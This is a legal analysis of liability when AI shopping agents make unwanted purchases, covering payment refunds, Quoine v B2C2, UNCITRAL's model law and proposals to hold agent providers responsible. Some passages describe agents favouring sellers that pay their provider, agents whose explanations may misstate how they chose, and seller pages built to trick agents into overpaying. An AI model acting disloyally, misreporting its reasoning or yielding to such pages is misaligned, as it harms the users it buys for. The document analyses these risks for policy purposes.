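With a direct debit, the payer gives a company standing consent to collect money from their account, often in varying amounts, but has a much stronger right to a refund. Under the EU's standard consumer scheme, the payer can get any payment back within eight weeks without giving a reason.

This refund can be used even when the agent has simply made a poor choice. Suppose the agent signs the family up for a gym membership that nobody wants, at €80 a month by direct debit. The family can get the latest payment back just by asking the bank, which recovers the money from the gym. The refund does not cancel the membership, so if the contract is valid, the gym can still demand its €80. But the family has the money during the dispute, and the gym has to decide whether €80 is worth pursuing.

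The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee entitles the payer to a full and immediate refund if the company or the bank makes an error, such as taking the wrong amount or collecting on the wrong date. It doesn't have the EU scheme's eight-week limit, but it is narrower because it covers only payment errors, and an unwanted gym membership is not in itself a payment error.

Variable recurring payments, a newer UK method, rely on limits set in advance. A customer authorises a regulated payment company to send money from their bank account to a particular payee. The consent includes a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the bank refuses anything above either limit. With caps of £100 per payment and £300 per month, an agent could pay a supermarket £100 three times in a month, but the bank would refuse a fourth payment that month or any single payment of £101.

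The family can therefore lose at most £300 a month. If the agent spends it on the wrong groceries, no equivalent of the Direct Debit Guarantee applies. The refund right for surprising amounts probably doesn't apply either, because the payment company sends the money at the payer's request rather than the supermarket collecting it. Each payee must also be named, which limits an agent that buys from many shops.

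The UK may expand the use of variable recurring payments. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) reports that a Treasury consultation in July 2026 proposed a new right of access to them, and that open banking legislation was due by the end of the year. The rules for payment firms had not changed by October.

In the same consultation, HM Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions still work when agents pay, according to Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026). The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow had found no government response by 16 November. Changing the rules on unauthorised transactions would not by itself help the family, because they had authorised the holiday.

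### Cancelling the purchase itself

The runner with the wrong-width shoes might find it easier to get a refund in Europe than the family with the wrong holiday. EU and UK consumer law generally gives people 14 days after delivery to cancel an online purchase of goods without giving a reason. A shop can't remove this right by calling the shoes a final sale, though the runner may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates.

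Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also gives people who pay by UK credit card a claim against the card issuer if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes what it sells. The claim generally covers items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. Like its US counterpart, it depends on a fault by the seller.

EU travel law may offer a more direct way to hold the agent's provider liable. Under the EU's package travel directive, a business that agrees to arrange a package is liable for errors it makes during the booking process, unless the traveller caused them. A flight and hotel for the same trip can form a package, depending on how the business sells them. If a court decided that the provider had agreed to arrange one, booking the wrong weekend could count as the provider's error. The provider would probably reply that it supplies a general shopping tool and is not a travel agency,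 and it might also say that the family's instructions were unclear.

The table shows who first bears the loss when a purchase was authorised but unwanted and the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

| Payment type | Approved each time or within limits | Who first bears the loss | Possible recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Either | User | Claim against the provider; notice to the bank stops later losses |
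| US credit card | Either | User, who can withhold the disputed amount during an investigation | Claim against the provider; a card dispute if the seller was also at fault |
| US business bank transfer | Either | Company | Its contracts with the provider and the seller |
| EU or UK card, exact amount approved | Each time | User | 14-day cancellation for most goods; claim against the provider; UK section 75 claim if the seller was at fault |
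| EU or UK card, amount left open | Within limits | User | Refund within eight weeks if the amount was unreasonably high; claim against the provider |
| EU direct debit | Within a standing consent | User, then the seller after a refund | Refund within eight weeks without a reason, but the seller can still claim the price |
| UK direct debit | Within a standing consent | User | Guarantee if there was an error in the payment; claim against the provider |
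| UK variable recurring payment | Within preset caps | User | 14-day cancellation for most goods; claim against the provider |

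## Quoine v B2C2: the court holds traders to contracts made by programs

The family with the wrong holiday owes the airline money only if software can make a contract that binds the person using it. Singapore's highest court considered that question after two trading programs made a series of absurd deals around midnight, while nobody at either company was watching.

### A password change and 13 trades

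Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users swapped cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also acted as a market maker, using a program that followed prices on other exchanges to place its own buy and sell orders, and it made about 98% of the platform's market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update this program to match. The program lost its price feed and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off, and over the next six days other traders used up the remaining orders.

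Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April the platform valued their positions against a nearly empty order book and calculated that the customers might not be able to repay. It then bought ether for them automatically at the best price on offer, without contacting them first.

The best price on offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran with little supervision. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed almost all of it. The program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange, and it could not run without at least one price. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback for an empty market, which was to sell each ether for 10 bitcoin. He had started with a much higher figure and cut it to 50, then to 10. The high price protected B2C2 if a sale went through when the program had no market prices to use,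 which Boonen thought was unlikely.

B2C2's program sold about 309 ether in 13 trades, at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin each, and received about 3,092.5 bitcoin. The market price had been about 0.04 bitcoin. At that price, the same ether would have sold for 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the platform did not check this and sold about 3,000 bitcoin on its behalf.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. It left the amount of damages for later.

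### Why the exchange could not cancel the trades

Under Quoine's terms of use, an order was "irreversible" once the platform had filled it. The judges read this as binding Quoine as well as its users, so cancelling the trades was a breach.

Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, which warned that it might cancel a transaction at an "aberrant value". But the statement did not change the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it a month before the trades without telling users that it would. The majority added that the clause would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the system had miscalculated, and both programs had traded at the prices their instructions produced. Quoine also asked the court to read an unwritten right to cancel into the contract. The judges refused, because such a right would contradict the promise that trades were irreversible.

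This part of the decision depends on Quoine's wording. An exchange could probably cancel trades made at extreme prices if it clearly reserved the power to do so and told its users.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine also argued that the trades themselves were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had made them by mistake. To address this, the court first had to explain how two programs can make a contract. It relied on an English case about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had agreed to do business through the software, so a policy bound them even before they knew it existed. In the same way, the traders on Quoine's platform had chosen to deal through programs, so they made a contract when one program accepted the other's offer, even though no human knew the terms.

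Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract in two ways. At common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably.

Pulsar and Tomita believed they were buying at close to the market price. The majority decided that this was a mistake about how the platform would work, and that such a mistake does not make a contract void at common law. This nearly settled the argument, but the judges also considered what B2C2 had known.

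Because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. It asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. What he learned later, up to the moment of the trades, also mattered. If he had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the program running to exploit it, the court could have counted that against him.

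There was no evidence that Boonen had planned the windfall. He would have had to foresee Quoine's fault, the thinning market and the forced purchases. The trial judge accepted that he set the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep its software working, and called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. His email did not count against him, because it showed only what he thought after the trades.

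### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel the trades, but he would have let it undo them under the equitable rules on mistake. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think people who use them accept every result, however bizarre.

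Mance also objected that the majority's test demanded too much foresight, since Boonen would lose only if he had known in advance that every possible sale at his fallback price must come from a mistake. Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness decided the case either, because a mouse could have caused the same fault by eating a cable.

The majority answered that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed the terms before a trade, and that a court should not add such a review afterwards. This argument has some practical force, because B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have protected innocent later buyers, but a firm that has to return bitcoin it no longer holds must buy it back at the current price.

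Mance probably has the better argument about knowledge. Under the majority's test, a trader who never thinks about what might go wrong is safer than one who does. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had worried that a rule based on what people knew when they traded would let anyone who used an algorithm escape the law of mistake entirely. The majority replied that a programmer need not foresee the exact error, only the type of mistake. That covers someone who deliberately sets out to exploit other traders' mistakes, but it does little about a windfall that nobody planned.

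### A program whose choices nobody wrote

The majority limited its reasoning to programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. An agent built on a language model may pick different shoes when given the same request twice, and no engineer decided on either pair. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

The rule that software can bind its user extends fairly easily to such agents. The traders were bound because they had agreed to deal through programs without knowing the terms in advance, and the runner who signs a mandate and walks away does the same. The runner could not easily object that somebody else wrote the agent, because Pulsar and Tomita had not written the software that bought for them either; it belonged to Quoine.

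The majority described the traders as content to accept what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their programmed parameters. Buying the runner a pair of shoes under the price cap clearly stays within such parameters. The judgment gives less guidance on a purchase above the cap. Mance doubted whether Quoine could bind Pulsar to sell bitcoin that Pulsar didn't have, but nobody had argued the point.

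The rule about knowledge is much harder to apply. Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm, so it was easy to treat what he knew as what B2C2 knew. Suppose instead that a shop accidentally lists a $1,200 laptop for $12, and a shopper's agent buys it while the shopper is asleep. A human buyer would realise the price was wrong. The engineers who built the agent know that shops sometimes make such errors, but they know nothing about this laptop and have no connection with the shopper beyond supplying the software.

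The majority also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which suggests that a court would consider what the shopper knew. The shop would then struggle to prove that the shopper knew of the mistake, unless the shopper had told the agent to look for pricing errors. The court checked Boonen's code for something close to that instruction and did not find it.

A language model can also produce evidence that Boonen's program could not. Before buying the laptop, the agent might write in its log that the price looked like a typing error. A court could treat this as the shopper's knowledge, much as a company can be taken to know what its employee knows, or it could decide that text from a model is not knowledge at all. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it depends on what a reasonable buyer would have thought, whether or not anyone actually thought it.

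### The American statute

In the United States, statutes already recognise contracts made by programs. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model text for state legislatures, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The section also covers contracts between a program and a person.

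Section 14 removes one objection to the contract and leaves the rest to other law. Under the third rule in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction*, the ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's software, such as ordering 100 pairs of shoes instead of 10, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. This protects a shopper who presses the wrong key on a shop's website, but it doesn't obviously protect the runner, whose own agent placed the order correctly but chose the wrong shoes. For errors outside these rules, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to other law, including the law of mistake, so an American court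 could face the same questions as the judges in Singapore.

It can also be unclear what the agent agreed to. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) gives the example of a household agent that buys a suitable replacement product from a merchant whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription. The user authorised the product but never saw the terms. Patel thinks such users could argue more strongly than ordinary online shoppers that the terms were unfair, because courts usually assume that a shopper had a chance to read them. Patel cites no decision about an AI agent and expects judges to apply familiar contract rules to the new facts.

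### The UN model law and unexpected actions

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Unlike the Singapore judgment, it expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, and it assumes that many users will rely on software run by another company.

Article 7 determines whose act it is when a system makes or accepts an offer. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to UNCITRAL's official guide (2025), a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. The user does not need to have known about each step. In the shoe purchase, these factors point to the runner, who set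 the limits and wanted the goods, even though the provider operates the agent. An unexpected result alone is not a reason to attribute the purchase to somebody else.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a limited way to escape. The other party cannot rely on what the system did if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

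The guide describes an action as unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms, had they known of the action from the start.

In *Quoine*, Pulsar could probably have met the first condition, since it had no reason to expect to pay 250 times the market price. Whether it could have met the second depends on the question that divided the judges. B2C2 should have known if the court imagines a reasonable trader watching the deal, but had no way to know if the court imagines one asleep at midnight with no sign of trouble. The drafters considered a rule on how to judge a person's state of mind when software acts, but left this to the courts. Article 8 would still be easier to satisfy than the majority's version of equity, because it does not require unconscionable conduct.

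The table applies the three approaches to purchases by the runner's agent. The outcomes are predictions, since no court has decided these examples.

| Purchase | Majority in *Quoine* | Mance's dissent | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-width shoes for $119, within the limits | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| The agent offers $1,190 for $119 shoes by mistake, and the seller's program accepts | Probably binding | Probably voidable | The seller probably cannot rely on it |
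| A seller designs a page to trick agents into paying ten times the price | Open to challenge | Probably voidable | The seller cannot rely on it |

The second row assumes that no software enforced the runner's price cap. The first row is the transaction that was authorised but unwanted, and none of the approaches helps with it. A reasonable shop would see nothing strange in selling ordinary shoes at an ordinary price, and it cannot know that the buyer has wide feet. The same is true of the wholesaler that sold 120 eggs to a café without a stove. The law of mistake works best when the other party can see the error, and sellers would not be able to see most of a shopping agent's poor choices.

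An agreement between the parties also overrides Article 8. A shop could write into its terms that buyers accept whatever their agents order, and the runner's agent might accept those terms unread. Businesses can likewise agree in advance on what happens when a program malfunctions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

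### Bound to the seller

The agent's purchase is attributed to the runner, so the runner is the buyer. The shop can keep the $119 because it dealt with the runner through the runner's software, and it does not have to investigate how the agent chose the shoes. This rule is sensible for sellers, who could hardly trade with agents if any customer could disown a purchase by blaming the model.

The ruling does not settle whether anyone else should compensate the person running the program for the loss. UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability and does not affect any claim a user may have against the company that supplies the system. Refunds from a bank or card issuer depend on payment law.

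*Quoine* illustrates the difference between these questions. Quoine's oversight caused the bad trades, but the court held it liable to B2C2 for cancelling them. If Quoine had let the trades stand, it would have kept its promise to B2C2, but Pulsar and Tomita would have had account balances thousands of bitcoin below zero. They could have tried to sue Quoine for its mistake, but its terms of use disclaimed responsibility for losses on the platform. The court did not have to decide whether such a claim would succeed, because neither customer was a party to the case.

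## Proposals to make the agent's provider answer for its judgement

In *Quoine*, the court held the people using trading programs to the deals those programs made. A shopper whose AI agent buys the wrong thing can expect to be held to the purchase too, and so has to seek compensation from someone other than the seller. If a human assistant had made the purchase, the shopper might have a claim against the assistant, because the law expects people who spend other people's money to use judgement as well as stay under a limit. Lawyers, payment companies and officials have suggested several ways to make the company behind an AI agent answer for the agent's judgement.

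### What a human agent owes

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who is told to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The principal doesn't name a courier, so the agent has implied authority to choose one. UPS costs $95 and the US Postal Service costs $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, an agent who picks UPS has probably acted reasonably. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded their authority and may have to pay the $50 excess.

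Implied authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, so an agent's real authority can also be narrower than the literal instruction. Suppose the agent learns at the counter that the recipient's office will be closed all the next day. Paying $95 for delivery at 9.30 that day would meet both conditions, but no sensible agent would think the principal wanted it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which requires agents to infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". Agents must sometimes also ask the principal what they want.

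The runner's agent bought the $119 standard-width pair as a final sale without breaking any signed limit. If the agent could read the runner's order history, and the last three pairs were all wide, a human assistant with the same history should have bought a wide pair or asked. A court could well decide that an assistant who bought the standard width anyway had no real authority for the purchase and owed the runner the $119. Without the history, the assistant would have had little reason to suspect a problem, and the runner would probably bear the loss.

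Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which obliges them to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal gets the widgets at the expected price, but the agent has no right to the $1,000. A court can make the agent hand it over, and the agent may lose their fee as well. Kolt lists other things the duty forbids, including helping the other side of a deal and using the principal's confidential information for somebody else. Because of this duty, principals don't need to write a rule against every way an agent could cheat them.

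Software cannot owe these duties, because a legal agency relationship requires the agent's agreement, which a program cannot give. Kolt adds that penalties deter people because people care about money and freedom, and AI agents by default care about neither. A developer could try to make an agent care about money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

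A duty of loyalty also doesn't address many bad purchases. Kolt observes that the usual problem with human agents is motive, while with AI agents it is often competence. For example, the agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove showed poor judgement rather than disloyalty. Human agents owe a separate duty of reasonable care, and a rule for providers would need an equivalent.

### Agency law as a standard for providers

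Kolt uses agency law to work out what designers and regulators should require, but doesn't propose applying it to AI agents directly. One suggestion is to presume that an agent was disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. To decide who should compensate a victim, Kolt would ask which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right. Relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design.

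In the runner's case, the answer to both questions is the provider, at least if it is a large company. The runner would need to show that the agent had access to the order history. Under a presumption of disloyalty, the provider would have to explain why the agent chose the standard width, which is much easier for the provider than for the runner because the provider holds the logs.

Kolt also warns against copying the rule in agency law that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much the principal controls the agent. Under that rule, companies could reduce their liability by controlling their AI agents less.

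Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification for software, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They would restrict what an agent can do by building limits into the interfaces it uses to place orders. They would have developers include loyalty among the values they train into models. The agent would also explain itself before and after it acts, so that the user could stop or reverse a mistake.

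They think some of these controls are arguably stronger than the legal controls on human agents. That is convincing for overspending, because an interface that rejects orders above $100 is better than suing somebody for $50 afterwards. It is less convincing for the shoes, because an interface that checked only the signed limits would accept that order. Better design also would not by itself return the runner's $119. Kolt thinks that translating loyalty into software is, on some level, the unsolved problem of AI alignment.

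Desai and Riedl could reply that a good explanation would have prevented the loss, since the runner could have stopped the purchase if the agent had written "I am buying the standard width, and the shop will not take it back". But the runner would then have to read a message before each purchase, which is close to per-transaction consent. After the purchase, an explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it chose. A log of the pages and files the agent opened would be more useful in a dispute.

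### Payments from merchants

A duty of loyalty is most useful when someone pays the provider to influence the agent's choice. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one for $450 and another for $425, and buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user sees a price under the limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

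Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but expects business models to change. Fees, paid placement or advertising would give a provider a conflict of interest that its users cannot see. Wagman compares this to the conflict facing financial brokers and advisers, which regulators addressed with disclosure and best-interest rules. Wagman argues that consumer agents need enforceable standards on whose interests they serve and how providers disclose payments, with independent checks.

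The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws for legislators, has proposed similar rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The consumer would still be bound by the contract with the seller, but the assistant's supplier would have to disclose conflicts of interest and let the consumer adjust the settings that guide the assistant's choices.

Suppose the shop that sold the runner's shoes had paid the provider $6, and another shop that paid nothing had a wide pair for $112. Under a duty like that of a human agent, the provider would have to give up the $6, and the runner could argue for the whole $119 if the payment had influenced the choice. If no shop had paid the provider, the runner would probably get no money under this duty.

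Disclosure may do little by itself, because people use agents partly to avoid reading such notices. A commission also doesn't prove that the agent would have chosen differently without it. Audits are a better answer to both problems. An auditor could give the agent the same thousand requests twice, once with commissions and once without, and count how often its choices changed. A user who sees only one purchase can't do that. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, discusses independent audits as a possible safeguard, along with "algorithmic nutrition labels" and protections against self-dealing, according to National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*

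Kolt raises a harder case, in which one company supplies both the buyer's agent and the seller's. This has already happened on a small scale in Project Deal, where Anthropic's models negotiated for everyone. The provider can't get the best price for both sides, so a rule could only require something less, such as keeping the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum secret from the other side's agent.

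### Mandates that record priorities

Wagman also wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and when the agent must ask them first. Wagman's example is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". If the runner's mandate had included that line, the agent would have disobeyed an instruction by buying the final-sale pair, and the runner would have a much stronger claim against the provider, with the signed mandate and the shop's terms as evidence.

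However, a longer mandate leaves more to argue about. Mondaq's *The Authority Problem* points out that machine-readable permissions may still not settle whether the user delegated a particular item, substitute or price. A runner might write that fit matters more than price. That should steer the agent towards the wide pair but doesn't settle whether it may spend $40 more on a slightly better fit. The runner also has to think of the relevant priority in advance, as with any other limit.

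Defaults would reduce this burden. A provider could turn on the rule about non-refundable purchases for everybody and let users turn it off. Shimizu and colleagues found that nearly everyone wanted to confirm final sales, which suggests that few people would object.

Another approach is to record which decisions the agent made alone. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a protocol that records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Such a record could show that the runner approved the price and the shops, while the agent alone chose the width and accepted the final sale. It would probably be more useful against the provider than against the shop, since retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

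### Whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance to the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly put certain losses from counterfeit cards on whichever party had not adopted the technology, which gave shops a strong reason to buy chip readers.

As an example of how the rule could work, suppose agents make 1,000 shoe purchases, including 20 final-sale pairs that don't fit. Each of those pairs costs its buyer $100, for a total of $2,000.

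| Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The provider's agent checks past orders and asks before a final sale | $200 | $1,500 | $1,300 |
| Each buyer spends two more minutes on instructions, at $20 an hour | $667 | $1,000 | $333 |
| The shop confirms the fit before every sale | $1,000 | $1,200 | $200 |

With these figures, the provider should bear the losses, because that gives it a reason to take the most worthwhile precaution. The answer would change if the runner were allergic to a type of glue and had never mentioned it, because the runner could prevent the problem by typing one sentence, while the provider could do almost nothing.

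This sensitivity to the facts is the rule's main difficulty. Arguing over who could have prevented a loss most cheaply would cost far more than a pair of shoes. The card industry avoided that argument by asking only whether each party had adopted the chip. A similar rule could make the provider pay whenever its agent buys a final-sale item without asking. The runner would need to show only the order marked "final sale", and the provider could avoid paying by producing a record of the runner's approval. Such a rule would sometimes make the wrong party pay, but it would be simple enough to use for a $119 purchase.

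Someone still has to write the rule, and Wagman doubts that companies will do it well through private standards, because each would prefer the loss to fall on another. A provider that could prevent a loss cheaply may also be too small to cover one, so Kolt's question about resources still matters. A rule that put losses on start-ups might also need to require insurance.

### A registry and legal terms that software can check

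Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are concerned with identifying who is legally responsible for an agent in the first place. Existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act. They cannot show who bears legal responsibility for it, or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes a system named Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to close it:

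1. A registry lists the agent and ties it to at least one identified legal person, such as a company.
2. The agent carries legal terms in a form that software can evaluate, with cryptography linking the terms to the agent.
3. When the agent tries to act, software checks the action against those terms. The terms can also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment.

The runner could use the registry entry and the record of the check to show which company was responsible for the agent and which terms applied. Those terms would still have to make the company liable for a poor choice. If nobody had written a term about width or final sales, the purchase might pass the check. The runner already knows who supplied the agent, so registration would help more if that agent had hired another agent, from a company the runner had never heard of, to find the shoes.

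Blycha and colleagues say AULA's limits include drafting, liability under ordinary common law and participants outside the system, and they leave testing it in practice as an open question. They argue for building it anyway because courts work too slowly for disputes between large numbers of agents. They also argue that strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, would discourage companies from using agents unless the companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. A registry could help, since an insurer would struggle to price the risk of errors by an agent it can't identify.

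### American Express's promise to pay

On 14 April 2026, American Express took a different approach, promising to protect customers from the cost of errors by registered AI agents without requiring them to prove that the provider was at fault. But this protection was promised for the future, and by mid-October the system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

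The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes how that system should work. Software captures the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and maximum budget, and the customer approves them. The system turns them into an identifier and a token, which the agent can use to obtain a payment credential in place of the card number. American Express receives the approved instructions before the agent buys anything and can compare the purchase with them.

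The terms published in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to US credit cards that the company issues. The agent must be registered and have sent American Express the approved instructions. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. American Express would then cover the whole price and other reasonable costs of the error. It may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice", and it can change the terms at any time.

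American Express would bear the loss at first. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would credit the customer if neither the customer nor the merchant had made a mistake. Musat (2026), in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*, adds that merchants would be protected from chargebacks when the agent was at fault. The excerpted terms don't make the provider repay American Express, so the provider may have little financial reason to improve unless American Express charges it or threatens to remove it from the register.

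The $119 pair would probably not qualify, because the runner approved "running shoes, under $120, by Friday" and the agent bought exactly that. If the approved instructions had specified a wide fit, American Express could compare that requirement with the shop's listing and pay the $119. If they had specified "comfortable" shoes, it could refuse the claim as subjective. That is understandable, since American Express cannot check whether shoes are comfortable, but it gives customers the least protection when they leave the most to the agent's judgement.

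An insurer could cover vaguer requests for a higher price. For a household whose agent makes 60 purchases a month, if 1% are unwanted and each costs $40 after any refund, the expected loss is

60 × 0.01 × $40 = $24 a month

before the insurer's own costs. With the 5% error rate assumed for the household earlier, it would be $120 a month, which few people would pay. It also matters who buys the insurance. A provider whose premium depends on its agent's record has a reason to reduce errors, while a provider whose users buy their own cover does not.

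### When the agent keeps to its instructions

At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. That would cover an agent that paid $139 for shoes with a $120 limit, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that obeyed every limit and still bought the wrong pair. The provider could have to bear that loss if instructions include what a sensible shopper would infer from three earlier purchases of wide shoes, but not if they include only the signed limits.

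Hill (2026), in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, reports a senior New York enforcement attorney's warning that a provider's terms of service might not fully protect it from lawsuits over mishandled money, and that consumers might be able to use product liability law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explains that the AI system would have to count as a product and be defective or lack adequate warnings. Even then, US courts generally use product liability to compensate for injuries and damaged property, so a consumer may not be able to recover the price of unsuitable shoes an agent bought.

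Some providers' contracts make the customer responsible instead. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. A new duty on providers would change very little if they could opt out of it through terms like these.

The table applies each proposal to the runner's $119 pair. The results are predictions, because no country is known to have applied any of these rules to a purchase by an AI agent.

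| Proposal | Who would pay | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties modelled on agency law | Provider, if a reasonable shopper would have noticed the width | The order history and proof that the agent could read it |
| Duty of loyalty | Provider, if a commission influenced the choice; otherwise the runner | The commission and the offers the agent rejected |
| Mandate with priorities | Provider, if the mandate required a question before a final sale and the provider is liable for disobedience | The mandate and the shop's terms |
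| Lowest cost of prevention, with a fixed rule for final sales | Provider | The order, and no record of approval |
| European Law Institute's rules | Runner in the first place; the supplier if it broke a duty that gives the runner a claim | The supplier's disclosures and the agent's settings |
| AULA | Whoever the registered terms make liable | The registry entry, the terms and the record of the check |
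| American Express's protection | Runner; American Express if the approved instructions specified a wide fit | The instructions, the listing and an attempted return |
| New York attorney's view | Provider, if the instructions include implied ones; otherwise the runner | The instructions and the order history |

The provider would hold much of this evidence. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that in many disputes, deciding who pays will be inseparable from deciding who can prove what happened. Requiring the provider to keep the agent's logs and give them to the user may therefore help the runner as much as a new right to compensation would.

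### Careless users, vague requests and false claims

Making providers pay for bad purchases would give users less reason to be careful. A runner who knows that the provider will refund shoes that don't fit may not bother to tell the agent what width to buy. To preserve some incentive to give good instructions, a rule could leave users with part of the loss, perhaps the first $25, or reject claims from users who ignored a clear question from the agent.

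Providers can also fairly object that a user who asks for "nice running shoes" could be unhappy with almost any pair. The test for implied authority accounts for this, because it depends on what the agent could reasonably have understood when it bought the shoes, not on whether the user was later disappointed. An agent that chose a returnable pair in the user's usual size and width would have a good defence even if the user hated the colour.

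Some users would lie, such as a runner who sees the same shoes for $70 the next day and claims to have wanted a wide fit all along. The runner's earlier orders would support or undermine the claim, depending on whether they were for wide or standard-width shoes. Requiring users to return the shoes, or give them to the provider if the shop refuses them, would stop people from keeping both the shoes and the money.

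Providers would pass on at least some of the cost of compensation in higher prices. In the insurance example, compensating every unwanted purchase would cost $24 a month per household, which could exceed the price of a subscription. Households already lose that $24 when they bear the losses themselves, so the new costs are false claims and the work of handling disputes. If false claims added 50%, they would cost another $12 a month. But a provider that had to pay might prevent some of the original losses.

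A provider might also protect itself by making its agent ask about every purchase, and then refuse compensation because users had approved requests they barely read. A rule could prevent this by counting an approval against the user only if the screen had shown the fact that later caused the dispute. The runner's approval would then protect the provider only if the screen had shown that the $119 pair was standard width and that the shop would not take it back.
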